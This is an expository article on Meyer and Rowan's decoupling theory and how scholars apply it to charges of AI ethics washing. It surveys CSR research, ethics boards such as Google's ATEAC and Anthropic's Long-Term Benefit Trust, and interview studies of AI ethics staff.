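# Meyer and Rowan's decoupling thesis and the charge of AI ethics washing

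## Meyer and Rowan's argument: formal structures adopted for legitimacy

In the sociology of organizations, decoupling means keeping an organization's formal structure (its official offices, positions, policies and programs) apart from its actual work, so that neither constrains the other. A factory that puts up No Smoking signs but lets people smoke beneath them is a small example. The idea comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two sociologists at Stanford University. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that many organizations adopt formal structures because these make them look proper and modern, and then shield the daily work from them. Researchers have since applied the idea to charities, large corporations and, lately, AI companies. Critics of AI companies suspect that their ethics principles, ethics boards and safety frameworks (a developer's published rules for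 testing its strongest models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds) are for show, and call this ethics washing.

### The older view

Most organization theorists of the 1970s saw formal structure as a way to coordinate work. Their reasoning went back to Max Weber's writings on bureaucracy. As markets expand and states centralize, work involves more people and more dealings between organizations, and organizations with clear offices and rules coordinate it better than their rivals. On this account, a firm sets up a personnel department because hiring has become too complicated to manage without one.

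Meyer and Rowan objected to this account's assumption that organizations operate as their formal structures prescribe. Researchers had repeatedly found that members broke rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure often fails to coordinate work, then the need for coordination cannot fully explain why modern societies have so much of it. Meyer and Rowan still thought that complex work calls for formal structure, but they proposed a second source for it.

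### Institutional myths and what they bring

The second source is legitimacy, which means that the public, investors, the state and staff accept an organization as proper and deserving of support. An organization earns legitimacy partly by following what Meyer and Rowan call institutional myths. These are rules about how to organize, and society takes them for granted as rational whether or not anyone has shown that they work.

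Meyer and Rowan use "myth" to mean something people accept without checking the results, not a falsehood. A large company that employs no economists may plan just as well as one that does, but it will have a harder time explaining itself. Some myths began as practices that were effective somewhere, and then laws, professional schools and public opinion made them compulsory everywhere. Others come from legislation. Powerful organizations also write their own habits into the rules. In one of the paper's examples, car makers try to shape the legal standards that define a satisfactory car.

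Meyer and Rowan argue in Proposition 3 that organizations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival, whether or not those elements improve the work. No Smoking signs, for example, protect a firm from charges of negligence, and in extreme cases from having the state close its building, "regardless of their enforcement". Econometric forecasts reassure investors even if nobody in the firm reads or believes them. After a failure, managers can also use the forecasts to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

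Some evidence supports this part of the argument. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied plans that tie a chief executive's pay to long-term results, using data from more than 400 corporations over ten years. Stockholders could react favorably when a company adopted such a plan, even if the company never put it into effect. The symbolic plans also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

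### Why approved rules get in the way of work

Adopting approved structures often causes trouble because they do not suit the work. Some cost money without improving the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, gains prestige, grants and perhaps better students, but gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. Approved rules are also general, so a standard medical treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. And the rules conflict with each other because they come from different parts of society. The paper suggests that many parties, from governments down to individual teachers, may claim the right to decide what a school teaches.

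Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and find a cost in each.

- An organization can resist the approved rules and stand on its efficiency. It may be unable to prove that efficiency, and it gives up a source of resources and stability.
- It can follow the rules rigidly and cut its outside ties. Staff and supporters then lose faith, because they can see that the organization no longer manages its dealings with the world.
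- It can admit, cynically, that its structure does not fit its work. The admission destroys the legitimacy that the structure was there to provide.
- It can promise reform. But to place the proper structure in the future is to concede that the present one is improper.

Under Proposition 4, an organization that depends on approved structures decouples, or separates, them from its activities and from each other, because any serious attempt to enforce them would make the inconsistencies public. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not inspect it closely. They keep goals vague and replace results with categories. Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and that schools produce students rather than learning. Hospitals try to ignore their cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff solve practical problems informally, often against the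 rules, and colleagues value the people who are good at this.

### Good faith and inspection

An organization in this condition could easily fall into chaos. Meyer and Rowan argue that most do not because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. People maintain this confidence by avoiding awkward subjects and overlooking anomalies. Proposition 5 states that the more an organization's structure derives from institutional myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, to its own members and to outsiders.

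Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that ceremony creates as "in no way fraudulent", though later writers have often used their argument as an accusation of hypocrisy. They argue that people who publicly commit to a structure also commit to making things work backstage. In their view, when the official rules do not fit the task, relying on this confidence may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. A gap between policy and practice is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anybody meant to deceive.

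Inspection threatens the arrangement because an inspector starts by doubting what everyone else has agreed to assume. Under Proposition 6, such organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation by both their own managers and outsiders. The inspection that remains tends to be ceremonial, showing that someone followed a procedure without testing whether the work achieves its purpose. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments mostly accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because that is easier and more predictable than investigating. Meyer and Rowan observed that the American federal government usually evaluated the social programs it only partly controlled and did not evaluate its own.

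Meyer and Rowan wrote that they took no position on the overall social effectiveness of decoupling, and they gave reasons on both sides. Decoupling shelters work from tests of efficiency, so it produces some ineffectiveness. It may also bind people to larger purposes, with benefits over the long run. The claim that decoupled policies are bad therefore needs support from outside the paper.

### Which organizations decouple

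The argument applies more strongly to some organizations than to others. Meyer and Rowan describe a scale with producers whose output customers can easily judge at one end. These producers' survival depends on efficiency. Organizations such as schools, research and development units and government bureaucracies are at the other end. They use uncertain methods to produce things that are hard to appraise, and their survival depends on confidence, which in turn depends on having the right structures. Car makers fall somewhere between, because a buyer or a regulator can inspect each car, whereas legal action "cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate".

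Organizations can move along this scale. Meyer and Rowan argue that American schools once gave fairly specific training, which outsiders judged by strict criteria of efficiency. The schools then redefined their product, moving toward ambiguous services that are harder to inspect and that outsiders judge by certification.

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, pointed out that Meyer and Rowan's paper uses "institutional" in two ways, a difficulty that defenders of the theory have never quite removed. People are supposed to take an institutionalized structure for granted as effective and necessary, which ought to make it a strong influence on what they do. Yet the same structures are supposed to have little connection with behavior. Insiders who know that a policy is a front hardly take it for granted. Tolbert and Zucker thought that resource dependence theory,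 a rival account in which organizations comply with whoever controls the resources they need, already explained much of this. The practices of tact and overlooking that Meyer and Rowan describe partly answer the objection, since people can go on believing in a structure that they take care not to examine. But the objection shows that "institutional" covers both structures that members believe in and structures that they merely put up with.

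### A test on share buybacks

Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper is theoretical. It draws on their qualitative research in schools but reports no measurements, and for two decades most of the evidence on decoupling came from case studies. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) tested the idea on a large sample, using share buyback plans, whose fulfillment is easy to measure. In such a plan, a company's board authorizes it to repurchase a stated number of its own shares but does not oblige it to buy any. Investors like these plans because they seem to show that managers will return spare cash instead of spending it on expansion for its own sake.

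The sample covered 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. These firms adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, against 148 in the preceding five years. For each year after adoption, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares that a company bought by the number still available under its plan. The average was 9%. (That is a yearly rate, so it does not mean that companies left 91% of every plan undone.)

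To find out which companies did less, they built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four measures: the executive's tenure compared with the directors', the share of directors who had joined after the executive, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their plans. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms that had decoupled, which suggests that the practice spreads by example. Both results held after controls for cash flow, debt, size, stock performance and industry, but the effect of the chief executive's power was small. In the main model, a one-unit rise in the index, roughly one standard deviation, went with a yearly repurchase rate 0.4 percentage points lower.

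The study supports the thesis but also complicates it. Formal policy and practice diverged to varying degrees across hundreds of firms. But Meyer and Rowan had explained decoupling by the needs of the organization, while Westphal and Zajac found that it also serves the organization's leaders, who keep control of the cash. The setting also fits poorly on the scale from easy to hard output, since it is easy to check whether a company bought its shares. Ease of checking protects against decoupling only if someone checks, and few people seem to have done so. Of the many finance studies of buyback announcements from the period, none considered that companies might not follow through.

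### Policies that companies carry out and that do not help

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, the kind discussed so far, an organization adopts a policy and does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries the policy out, but the policy does little for its stated goal. They argued that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two, because demands for accountability now push organizations to do what their policies require. Where nobody can tell how the means relate to the goal, monitoring makes internal structures more complex, leads to endless reform, and diverts resources from the core purpose.

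Stricter enforcement of an empty policy can bring practice back into line with it, which scholars call recoupling, but Wijen (2014) argued in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that this can also widen the gap between means and ends. The argument concerns opaque fields, where observers struggle to see what organizations do, identify causes and effects, and measure results. Wijen's main case is voluntary standards for sustainable and fair trade. Because cheating is hard to spot in such fields, the people who write a standard need concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and a single set of best practices. But the problems they want to solve have complex causes and differ from place to place, so uniform rules fit many places badly and forbid local solutions that would have worked better.

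A ban on child labor is clear, and an auditor can check it. In very poor regions, though, it can cut a family's income and with it the children's chances of going to school, as some small farmers told critics of the Fairtrade label. Wijen suggests that limiting hours and tasks and requiring employers to provide schooling might protect children better there, but such a rule is harder to police.

Wijen's argument is conceptual, with illustrations, and does not measure how often stricter enforcement backfires. The trade-off may not arise in a transparent field such as athletics, where strict doping tests need not get in the way of fair play. Wijen also proposes ways to soften the trade-off, such as training members to share a standard's goals and allowing local variants under a few universal principles.

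Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to using "decoupling" for policies that fail to reach their goals. Decoupling in the 1977 sense is about keeping legitimacy, they argued, whereas an ineffective policy is a technical problem. Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replied that Meyer and Rowan had themselves described myths as presenting structures as rational means to desirable ends. Both sides have a point, but the distinction matters in practice either way, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its policy without learning whether the policy does any good.

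### What the thesis leads one to expect

The thesis predicts that organizations in the same line of business will have similar formal structures but quite different practices when outsiders cannot easily judge their output. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, found something like this when they interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of these charities, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The plans differed remarkably, and so did their use. Some directors believed fervently in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice.

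One should also expect goals too vague for any result to count as failure, and little published data on outcomes, even from organizations that publish a good deal about their procedures. Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Competitors may share a structure because it works, and some outcomes are hard to measure. The way organizations are inspected is therefore better evidence. If the thesis holds, inspectors will mostly confirm that a policy exists and that someone followed the steps, and neither the organization nor its overseers will press to learn whether the policy changed the work.

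## Deception, decoupling or aspiration: how the gap is explained

When an AI company publishes ethics principles that its products do not follow, critics usually call it ethics washing. The term is modeled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises a concern for the environment that it does not act on. Scholars define ethics washing in many ways, but in most definitions a company signals a commitment to ethics that its intentions or behavior do not match. A company that behaves badly but makes no claims about ethics is therefore not ethics washing.

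### Intention or behavior

Some definitions of ethics washing focus on its purpose. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined it as organizing and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Other definitions focus on what a company does. In *Digital ethicswashing*, a systematic review, Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024) describe misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI with no substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, combines the two, describing companies that use the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behavior.

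The choice matters because the same company can count as ethics washing under one kind of definition and not under the other. Suppose a firm sets up a review board only because its lobbyists hope to head off a new law, but the board then stops two products. The firm is ethics washing if the definition depends on its purpose, but not if it depends on its behavior. The reverse is true of a firm whose founders sincerely believe in their principles but whose product teams never read them.

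Behavior is easier to observe than intentions, which tend to come out only through leaked documents, lawsuits or former employees. But a purely behavioral definition of ethics washing misses the use of voluntary codes to hold off stricter laws, which worries Metzinger. A company could use a code this way while keeping every promise in it.

### Ethics talk as a strategy

Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote one such code, the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. He wanted the guidelines to contain red lines, uses of AI ruled out without exception, but the final text had no non-negotiable ones. Companies held 23 of the group's 52 seats, and only four members were philosophers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, was also disappointed, and Haggstrom (2019) endorsed the charge that industry cultivates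 ethical debates to buy time.

As AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* summarises it, Metzinger's reasoning behind the charge is that a longer debate about ethics delays laws that would disrupt a company's business. He made a similar complaint about universities in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), warning that technology firms pay for academic research on AI ethics to create an illusion of action.

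This is evidence about who was in the group and what it produced, and only indirectly about motive. Companies were the largest bloc but not a majority. AlgorithmWatch also reports that two academics in the group, an ethicist and a philosopher, threatened to withdraw if the text kept its concerns about long-term risks such as superintelligence, so industry was not solely responsible for weakening the text. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise to take no pride in, but also the best in the world on the subject.

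Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, also blames policymakers. Those who cannot or will not regulate turn to ethics as the easier option, and ethics becomes "the new 'industry self-regulation.'" On one conference panel, for example, a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, stressed how ethically the company acted and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with no legal basis. Wagner also asks why the European Commission wanted to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it could simply have called for those rights to apply to digital technology. Rights restated as ethics cannot be enforced in court. The Commission threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, and Wagner concludes that companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before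 the Commission made them binding.

If Wagner is right, the state takes part in the arrangement, much as the overseers in Meyer and Rowan's theory accept an organization's credentials at face value. "Deception" is then an awkward word for it, because the state is one of the parties supposedly deceived and prefers not to check.

Wagner does not condemn ethics work as such, and credits many of its advocates with thinking long and hard. Serious work, in Wagner's view, meets at least six conditions:

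- It involves everyone affected, early and regularly.
- It provides for independent outside oversight.
- It makes clear how and why the company took its decisions.
- It keeps to a stable list of standards and justifies the choice of them.
- It does not substitute ethics for fundamental or human rights.
- It states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

An outsider can check most of these without knowing anybody's motives.

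### Ethics bashing

Some critics go further than Wagner and treat all ethics work as a front, which the legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls ethics bashing. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2021) argues that such critics make several mistakes. They treat ethics and law as alternatives, although people who write and interpret laws routinely make moral commitments. They confuse moral reasoning with the self-interested politics of a corporate ethics board, even though calling a company's ethics program wrong is itself a moral argument. And they contrast narrow "ethics" with broad "justice", when any serious ethics has to deal with injustice.

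Bietti concludes, however, that much of the companies' ethics work "remains a façade". Bietti considers intentions a poor test of this work, since many people join it hoping to do some good, and looks instead at how far they may take a question. An in-house ethicist might be free to report that a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than black people, but not to ask whether the police should have the system at all. Even a useful body can do harm by narrowing the debate. Bietti's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. The board may make those rulings fairer while drawing attention away from the algorithms that determine what users see.

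### Decoupling, by design or not

The decoupling explanation does not need a schemer. AI companies face customers who want capable products, investors who want growth, and staff, journalists and officials who want assurance that somebody is thinking about the consequences. These demands conflict, and Meyer and Rowan would expect a company to adopt the structures that people expect of it and to let the product teams carry on much as before. The people in the ethics office may be entirely sincere. The spread of AI principles fits this account: Green cites a count of 36 prominent statements in which the yearly number rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018, with much the same themes in most of them. (It also fits the duller possibility that many people noticed the same problems at once.)

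Whether decoupling is usually deliberate is partly an empirical question, and in *Faking It or Muddling Through?* Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied it directly. They looked at corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what a firm does for society beyond its legal and economic obligations. They matched 17 multinational corporations from seven sectors in pairs and threes by industry, size and geographic reach. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they conducted 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

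The firms looked alike on paper. They all published ethical codes and reported on their social and environmental performance, and all but one had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles. The exception was among the firms that did the most in practice. To measure practice, the researchers looked at whether CSR affected performance targets, managers' appraisals, strategic decisions and daily operations. They then found two combinations of conditions associated with decoupling.

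Three firms, in food, energy and mining, decoupled on purpose. Their activities were hard for outsiders to see, and their managers saw CSR mainly as a way to reduce risk. An executive at the energy company described its attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better." All three firms put the CSR unit under communications or corporate relations.

Three other firms, two in high technology and one in chemicals, fell into decoupling through confusion. Outsiders could see fairly well what these firms were doing, so concealment would have been difficult. But outsiders disagreed among themselves about the firms' responsibilities to society, and so did managers. Headquarters left the policy to regions and business units, which interpreted it in their own ways or copied it badly. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought its head office did not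 know enough about conditions there.

Firms under the same pressures also responded differently. One of the two food companies used the lack of scrutiny to avoid carrying out its policy. The other implemented its policy because its managers saw CSR as a source of business and wanted partners to trust them.

The sample is small, the judgments of intent rest largely on what people told interviewers, and the two combinations account for only a little over half of the decoupling the researchers measured. Still, six companies with similar gaps between policy and practice split evenly on intent, so intent can't be inferred from the gap alone. Outsiders could watch the high-technology firms of 2005 relatively easily, but today's AI developers are harder to watch because their models and training methods are mostly secret. In that respect they resemble the food companies, where the outcome depended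 on whether managers saw the policy as an opportunity or a cost.

### Words that run ahead of conduct

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that talking about ideals a company has not reached can stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully lives up to them. They therefore reject the assumption that a gap between words and action is always a problem to remove. Meyer and Rowan considered the promise of reform a weak remedy, but Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen think it can help bring about change.

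Their later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), explains the mechanism with ideas from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people do things by speaking. When a company announces a new sustainability policy in public, the official setting gives its words the force of a commitment. What follows depends on how listeners, including the speakers themselves, respond to the words. An AI company's engineers, customers and critics can quote a published principle back at it. The three set sincerity aside because a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and does not determine whether the words have an effect. They do not claim that talk always leads to action, which may cost more than the company expected or conflict with its other goals, and they criticize theories that treat talk as enough on its own.

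One company in the study by Crilly and colleagues, a bank with a mediocre record, behaved roughly as this account predicts. It had adopted its CSR policy only in 2004, after the other firms, and later ratings suggested that its practice was catching up.

*When Aspirational Talk Backfires* (Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, 2022) examines how employees react when a company's practice falls short of its words. The researchers studied an award-winning cosmetics company known as a pioneer of sustainability. Its high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, and some employees, but not others, saw hypocrisy when its practice fell short. The researchers attribute the difference to whether employees judged by consequences or by duty, and to the motives and results they perceived. Scholars who define ethics washing are divided in much the same way. The researchers conclude that even a highly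 committed company may be accused of hypocrisy.

An experiment on corporate mission statements suggests the same. In *Not Walking the Talk*, Andrassy, Burke and Stern found that people initially worked harder for a firm with a social or environmental mission than for one that promised shareholder value. But when a firm later had to choose between social or environmental goals and profit, its choice could do it more harm if it had claimed such a mission.

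These results limit the aspirational account without refuting it. High-minded talk does motivate people, as the account claims. But the account also requires disappointed employees to push for change, and they may just as well lose faith or leave. A study of one cosmetics company cannot show which is more common. At the least, ambitious words risk the goodwill of the employees the company needs to carry them out.

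### The market objection

A theory built on schools and hospitals may not fit AI companies at all. Meyer and Rowan expected tight control, and therefore little decoupling, where customers can easily judge output. AI companies seem to meet that condition, because they sell in competitive markets where a customer who dislikes one model can switch to another.

But buyers can judge some things about a product better than others. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a model writes code that runs, but cannot tell whether the developer collected the training data fairly, whether the model treats job applicants of different races alike over thousands of decisions, or whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. Many of these harms also fall on people who never bought the product and so have no purchase to withhold. Competition may even widen the gap, since a developer that skips an expensive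 precaution saves money and its customers see no difference.

Meyer and Rowan allowed for this, noting that firms in markets that stress efficiency still build units whose relation to production is unclear. They listed safety departments among the units whose worth accountants assume without measuring. The objection therefore holds for a model's usefulness, where one should expect close control, but mostly fails for its ethics and safety. It still partly holds there when failures are visible and embarrassing, as when a chatbot insults a bank's customers, or when a large corporate buyer can insist on an audit. This division between usefulness and safety is not permanent, since a good public test would make a model's safety easier to judge.

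### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the disagreement is over two questions of fact: whether the ethics structures constrain the work, and whether the gap between words and conduct narrows or widens over time. If ethics talk is a strategy against regulation, companies should override the structures whenever they become expensive and lose interest in them once the threat of a law recedes. If the structures are decoupled from the work, the gap should last for years while policies and offices multiply. If the talk is aspirational, practice should move toward the words, and there should be cases in which somebody used a published principle to stop or change something the company wanted to do.

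The answers would not settle intent, because firms that faked their commitment and firms that proceeded without a clear plan both left their policies largely unimplemented. Establishing intent requires evidence from inside the firm, such as whom the ethics unit reports to and what executives told each other. The aspirational account has a different weakness in that it sets no deadline. Unless a company says when it expects to meet its ideals, its defenders can always reply that it is still working towards them.

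## Do ethics principles, boards and teams affect AI products?

An ethics office can change a company's products only if the people who build them have to take its advice into account. Engineers may ignore the office even if its members are sincere and their advice is sound. Whether an office is merely symbolic therefore depends on its power to get other units to do what they would not otherwise have done.

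### A test of power

In 1971 the organization theorist David Hickson and colleagues proposed a theory of why some units in an organization have more power than others. In this theory, a unit has power if it meets each of three conditions at least to some degree. All three apply readily to an AI company's ethics office.

- The unit copes with uncertainty for the organization. Nobody knows in advance how people will misuse a new model or how regulators will react to it. An ethics office meets this condition if its judgment on such questions influences what the company builds and releases.
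- The unit is hard to replace. An ethics office needs people who understand both ethics and machine learning and who can work with engineers. It meets this condition if the company could not easily find them elsewhere.
- The unit is central. Its work connects with the work of many other units, and the company's main business would soon suffer if it stopped. An ethics office might achieve this by placing ethicists in product teams or by reviewing every model before release.

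Outsiders can look for signs that an ethics office has power, such as whether projects need its approval, whether it has ever refused to give it, and whether other units obey its decisions. A company that advertises its ethics office should answer these questions publicly. If it won't, there is reason to suspect that the office has little power, though the refusal doesn't prove it.

A for-profit company rarely considers an ethics office indispensable unless it is pressured to. Customers might demand proof of ethical review, a government might fine companies that skip it, or investors and hard-to-replace engineers might threaten to leave. All of these pressures are hard to sustain.

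The test is demanding, since even a powerless office may do some good by getting a few researchers to think about consequences. It also measures influence rather than ethics, so an ordinary legal department would pass it easily. A compulsory review that approved everything would change nothing, but it would look central because no product could launch without its approval. An office's record of decisions is therefore better evidence of its influence than its place on the organization chart.

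### Google's advisory council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to help it apply its AI principles to hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's research and product teams could ignore their recommendations. People inside and outside the company objected to the choice of members, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

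ATEAC fails the test most clearly on centrality. No team's work depended on it, and closing it did not noticeably disrupt Google's research. The council had no say in decisions, so it could not have managed uncertainty for anyone, even if it discussed uncertain questions intelligently. Google also went on without its members' expertise, though that expertise may have been rare.

The council never did any work, so this judgment concerns only its design. Advisers without formal authority sometimes persuade people, but the episode fits Meyer and Rowan's account of structures that organizations adopt for legitimacy. Google had little other reason to keep the council once it began to damage the company's legitimacy.

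### Powerful offices and ethics washing

A company can engage in ethics washing even if its ethics office has real power, because the office may have too few resources. A small team might review early research projects well but have nobody to check finished products, while the company advertises its principles as if they governed everything.

The company's commitment may also be selective. Its ethics office might normally review each system before release but skip the review when a deadline is close. The staff involved may honestly believe the system is safe. If this happens regularly, though, the company is not doing what it tells the public it does.

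The worst case is co-option, in which people who are behaving badly use the office for their own ends, so its power makes things worse. An office might ensure that researchers get informed consent from their subjects while also helping to cover up misconduct that would be expensive if exposed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has far more formal power than ATEAC had. Its trustees, who are intended to have no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of the company's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not think this legal form was enough on its own.

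The trust's formal power has grown roughly as planned. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which the trust would first choose one of five directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the trust as having general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

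The trust has no vote on most other matters that go to stockholders. On those matters, including elections for the remaining board seats, a single share owned by the seven co-founders' holding company will carry 50.1% of the voting power. Employees will get shares with voting rights only on certain matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave.

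The trust can influence highly uncertain decisions, such as whether to release a model, through the directors it chooses. It is also hard to replace, because nobody else can fill its seats. It is weakest on centrality, since engineers do not need the trustees' approval to do their daily work. Its board majority also depends on filling those seats. Earlier in October, the blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant and that the chief executive broke ties. The vacancy left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats.

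None of this shows whether the trust has affected a product. An older critique, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The agreement governing the trust is still not public, as loops pointed out, so outsiders cannot fully answer that objection. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but a case where those directors delayed a release management wanted would be better evidence of influence. A lack of open conflict would be ambiguous, because the directors might agree with management, or managers might drop plans they expect the board to reject.

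### What ethics staff describe

Researchers studying daily work have mostly had to ask the people who do it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to apply decoupling directly to AI ethics workers, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus.

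The ethics workers found most product teams friendly, but they had no authority, and launch dates came first. Teams often consulted them at the end of development, when a model was already trained and any serious change would delay the product. Morgan, a former engineer (all names are pseudonyms), said that sometimes no vice president would let the ethics team get in the way of a launch. A director at another large company, which academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed.

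Performance targets made this worse. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to express their own results in numbers. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that failing to restrain the platform would lose more money than restraining it, and he did not think he saw any while he was there. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness wanted to know whether to aim for a score of 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

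Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on. James, for example, had three bosses in three months. Because so much depended on individuals speaking up, those who did took a personal risk. Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company, but he left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

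Some ethics workers brought practice closer to policy, at least for a time. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Dave found out who had influence on a team and made sure they attended when he presented his results. When ethics workers joined a project early, their suggestions could change its direction. But success depended on who was on the team, so similar problems could get very different treatment. Ali and colleagues therefore reject both the companies' claims of structural reform and the view that all of the companies' ethics work is ethics washing.

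Many people declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and there is no way to know whether their accounts would have been better or worse. The researchers did not check what participants told them against the products. They also asked ten product managers from their own networks whether their companies had an AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team, which is suggestive, but the number is very small.

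Ali and colleagues call AI ethics a prime candidate for means-ends decoupling, in which a company carries out a policy that does little to achieve its goal. Some of their evidence fits, such as staff spending time trying to measure things that may not be measurable. Much of the rest looks more like policy-practice decoupling, in which a company does not carry out its policy, as when it promises fair products but its teams never consult the people who check for fairness.

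### Reviews that happen and products that stay the same

By 2023 some companies had made ethics review a routine part of releasing a product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. They asked separately whether ethics practices had become established and whether those practices changed products, which makes their study the clearest evidence of means-ends decoupling.

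At the more advanced companies, product teams had to pass several reviews and submit risk assessments and test results. These reviews were at least partly substantive, since some senior leaders read the documents closely and asked about data that looked cherry-picked, and reviewers could require essential changes before a release. Other companies built fairness measures into the systems engineers already had for comparing versions of a product.

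Getting a product team to act on the results was harder. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before launch and learned that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered the feature too attractive to lose and kept it, but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

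Staff tended to win changes by arguing that the law required them, that they would make the product better, or that the company was already in a public crisis. One participant said that a single lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives. The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to the ethics work that remains when staff can win only on those grounds. Problems that affect few users, or that no law is likely to cover, get little attention. One product manager saw "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if skipping it carried no legal risk and doing it hurt the product's results.

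Several participants did not mind, since they thought their job was to supply information and that product managers should make the final decision. This division of labor is defensible, but it means a company can have a busy and competent ethics team whose findings nobody has to act on.

### Product managers and the search for who decides

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, using 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that executives set, although ethics workers often describe them as the people who decide. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with ethics. One, called Peter, said he trusted that his colleagues had approved the tool. This trust is very close to the good faith that Meyer and Rowan thought held decoupled organizations together,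 and it can leave nobody making the decision.

About 80% of those surveyed reported at least one responsible practice with generative AI. The easier practices were more common. While 46.9% had considered and protected data privacy, 30% had tested for bias and only 14.2% had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Smith and colleagues regard the easier steps as partial recoupling, since individuals can take them without waiting for their company to reward them.

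People whose companies had leadership commitment, principles or policies on AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices. This is evidence against complete decoupling, which would leave practice much the same with or without a policy. The researchers describe some practices as up to fourteen times more likely, but this overstates the difference because the figure is a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). If 5% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, multiplying the odds by 14.44 would raise the share to about 43%, which is less than nine times as many.

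The same people reported both the policies and the practices, so the link may partly reflect how much attention each person paid. The sample included people who only used AI tools at work, in industries such as retail and manufacturing, so the percentages don't describe AI developers in particular. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees.

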